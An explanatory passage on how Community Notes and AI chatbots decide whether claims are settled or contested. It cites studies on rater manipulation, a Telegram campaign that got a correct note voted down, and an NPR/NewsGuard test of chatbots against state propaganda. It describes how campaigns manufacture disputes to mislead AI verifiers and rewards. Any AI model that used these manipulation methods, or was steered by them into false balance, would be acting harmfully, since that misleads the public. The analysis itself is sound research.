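Community Notes displays few of the notes people write. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that this share had been falling since May 2024. Languages with few notes fare worst. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no helpful notes.

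Accurate notes are also less likely to pass when they cover polarizing subjects such as national elections, according to research cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). This follows from the formula, which pushes a true note's score towards zero if one party's supporters reject it, just as it would if the evidence were evenly balanced.

A developer therefore shouldn't read "needs more ratings" as "contested", because many notes with that label have simply reached too few people. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings, effectively the minimum for display. More AI-written notes won't fix this shortage, because they compete for the same volunteers. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 notes that an AI drafted and people helped revise. The feedback made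 the notes more helpful, but X displayed them less often than other notes, largely because too few people took part.

A displayed note is much better evidence. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Wojcik's team designed the system to miss good notes rather than risk displaying bad ones.

That protection could fail under attack. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note and nobody was polarized, the code hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it hid more than 40% of them in every condition. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful. That looks like a worst case, given how accurate the real vaccine notes were.

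In the same simulations, the system broke down once about 12% of raters consistently voted against notes they recognized as helpful. The filter removes raters who depart from the consensus, but by that point these raters had shifted the consensus. People have tried to suppress notes this way on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting the channel's false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day.

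The crowd can also treat an open question as settled. The formula checks for agreement across one divide, in practice the one between left and right, and scientists don't split that way over alcohol. If people in both parties believe that red wine protects the heart, a note supporting that belief could pass easily.

### Manufactured disputes

Some disputes are manufactured. A campaign can publish a false story on many websites, and a verifier that counts documents will then find that sources disagree.

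In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had recently spread (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). For each narrative, the team wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the team asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

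To count as a debunk, a response had to open with an accurate answer, analyze the claim or its sources correctly, and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. They were also less likely than a first page of search results to leave a falsehood completely unchallenged. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

Some replies were cautious but wrong. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. *Le Point* had never published it, and pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph. A reward given for any sufficiently tentative answer might have been given for this one.

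Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is what a propaganda campaign tries to bring about. The better replies addressed where a claim came from. For example, ChatGPT's reply to a question about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president included a note that the numbers seemed to originate with Chinese state media. A verifier could also trace each side of a dispute to its origin.

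All 15 narratives were false, so a chatbot that rejected every premise would have earned a perfect score. The test measures how often chatbots treat false claims as open questions or as true, but not whether they also dismiss real disputes as propaganda. The team relied on NewsGuard's fact checks for the right answers, which made NewsGuard the judge of what was settled.

### Comparing the mistakes

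The candidates fail in different circumstances.

| Who sorts the claims | May treat a settled claim as open when | May treat an open claim as settled when |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Unreliable pages contradict good ones | Its search returns only one side |
| Expert body | It has not finished its review | Its members share an untested assumption |
| Chosen sources | The list includes outlets that repeat a false story | The list leaves out one side's research |
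| Government | The truth embarrasses it | It needs a firm answer to support a policy |
| Agreement across divides | One camp rejects the evidence, or few people vote | Both camps share a belief that scientists still question |

Whether false certainty or false balance does more harm depends on the subject. Their relative harm determines how confident a developer should be before treating a claim as settled, just as the penalty for a wrong answer set the threshold for abstention. If false certainty would do three times as much harm as false balance, the developer should be at least 75% sure. That threshold might suit claims about a new drug whose trials conflict. For vaccines and autism, where false balance could lead parents to refuse vaccination, the ratio may be reversed, which would lower the threshold to 25%.

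The threshold for treating a claim as settled also affects how easy the system is to manipulate. If a developer requires near certainty, a campaign can move a claim into the contested group by creating enough doubt about it, without convincing anyone that its own story is true. The reward would then teach the model to present both sides.
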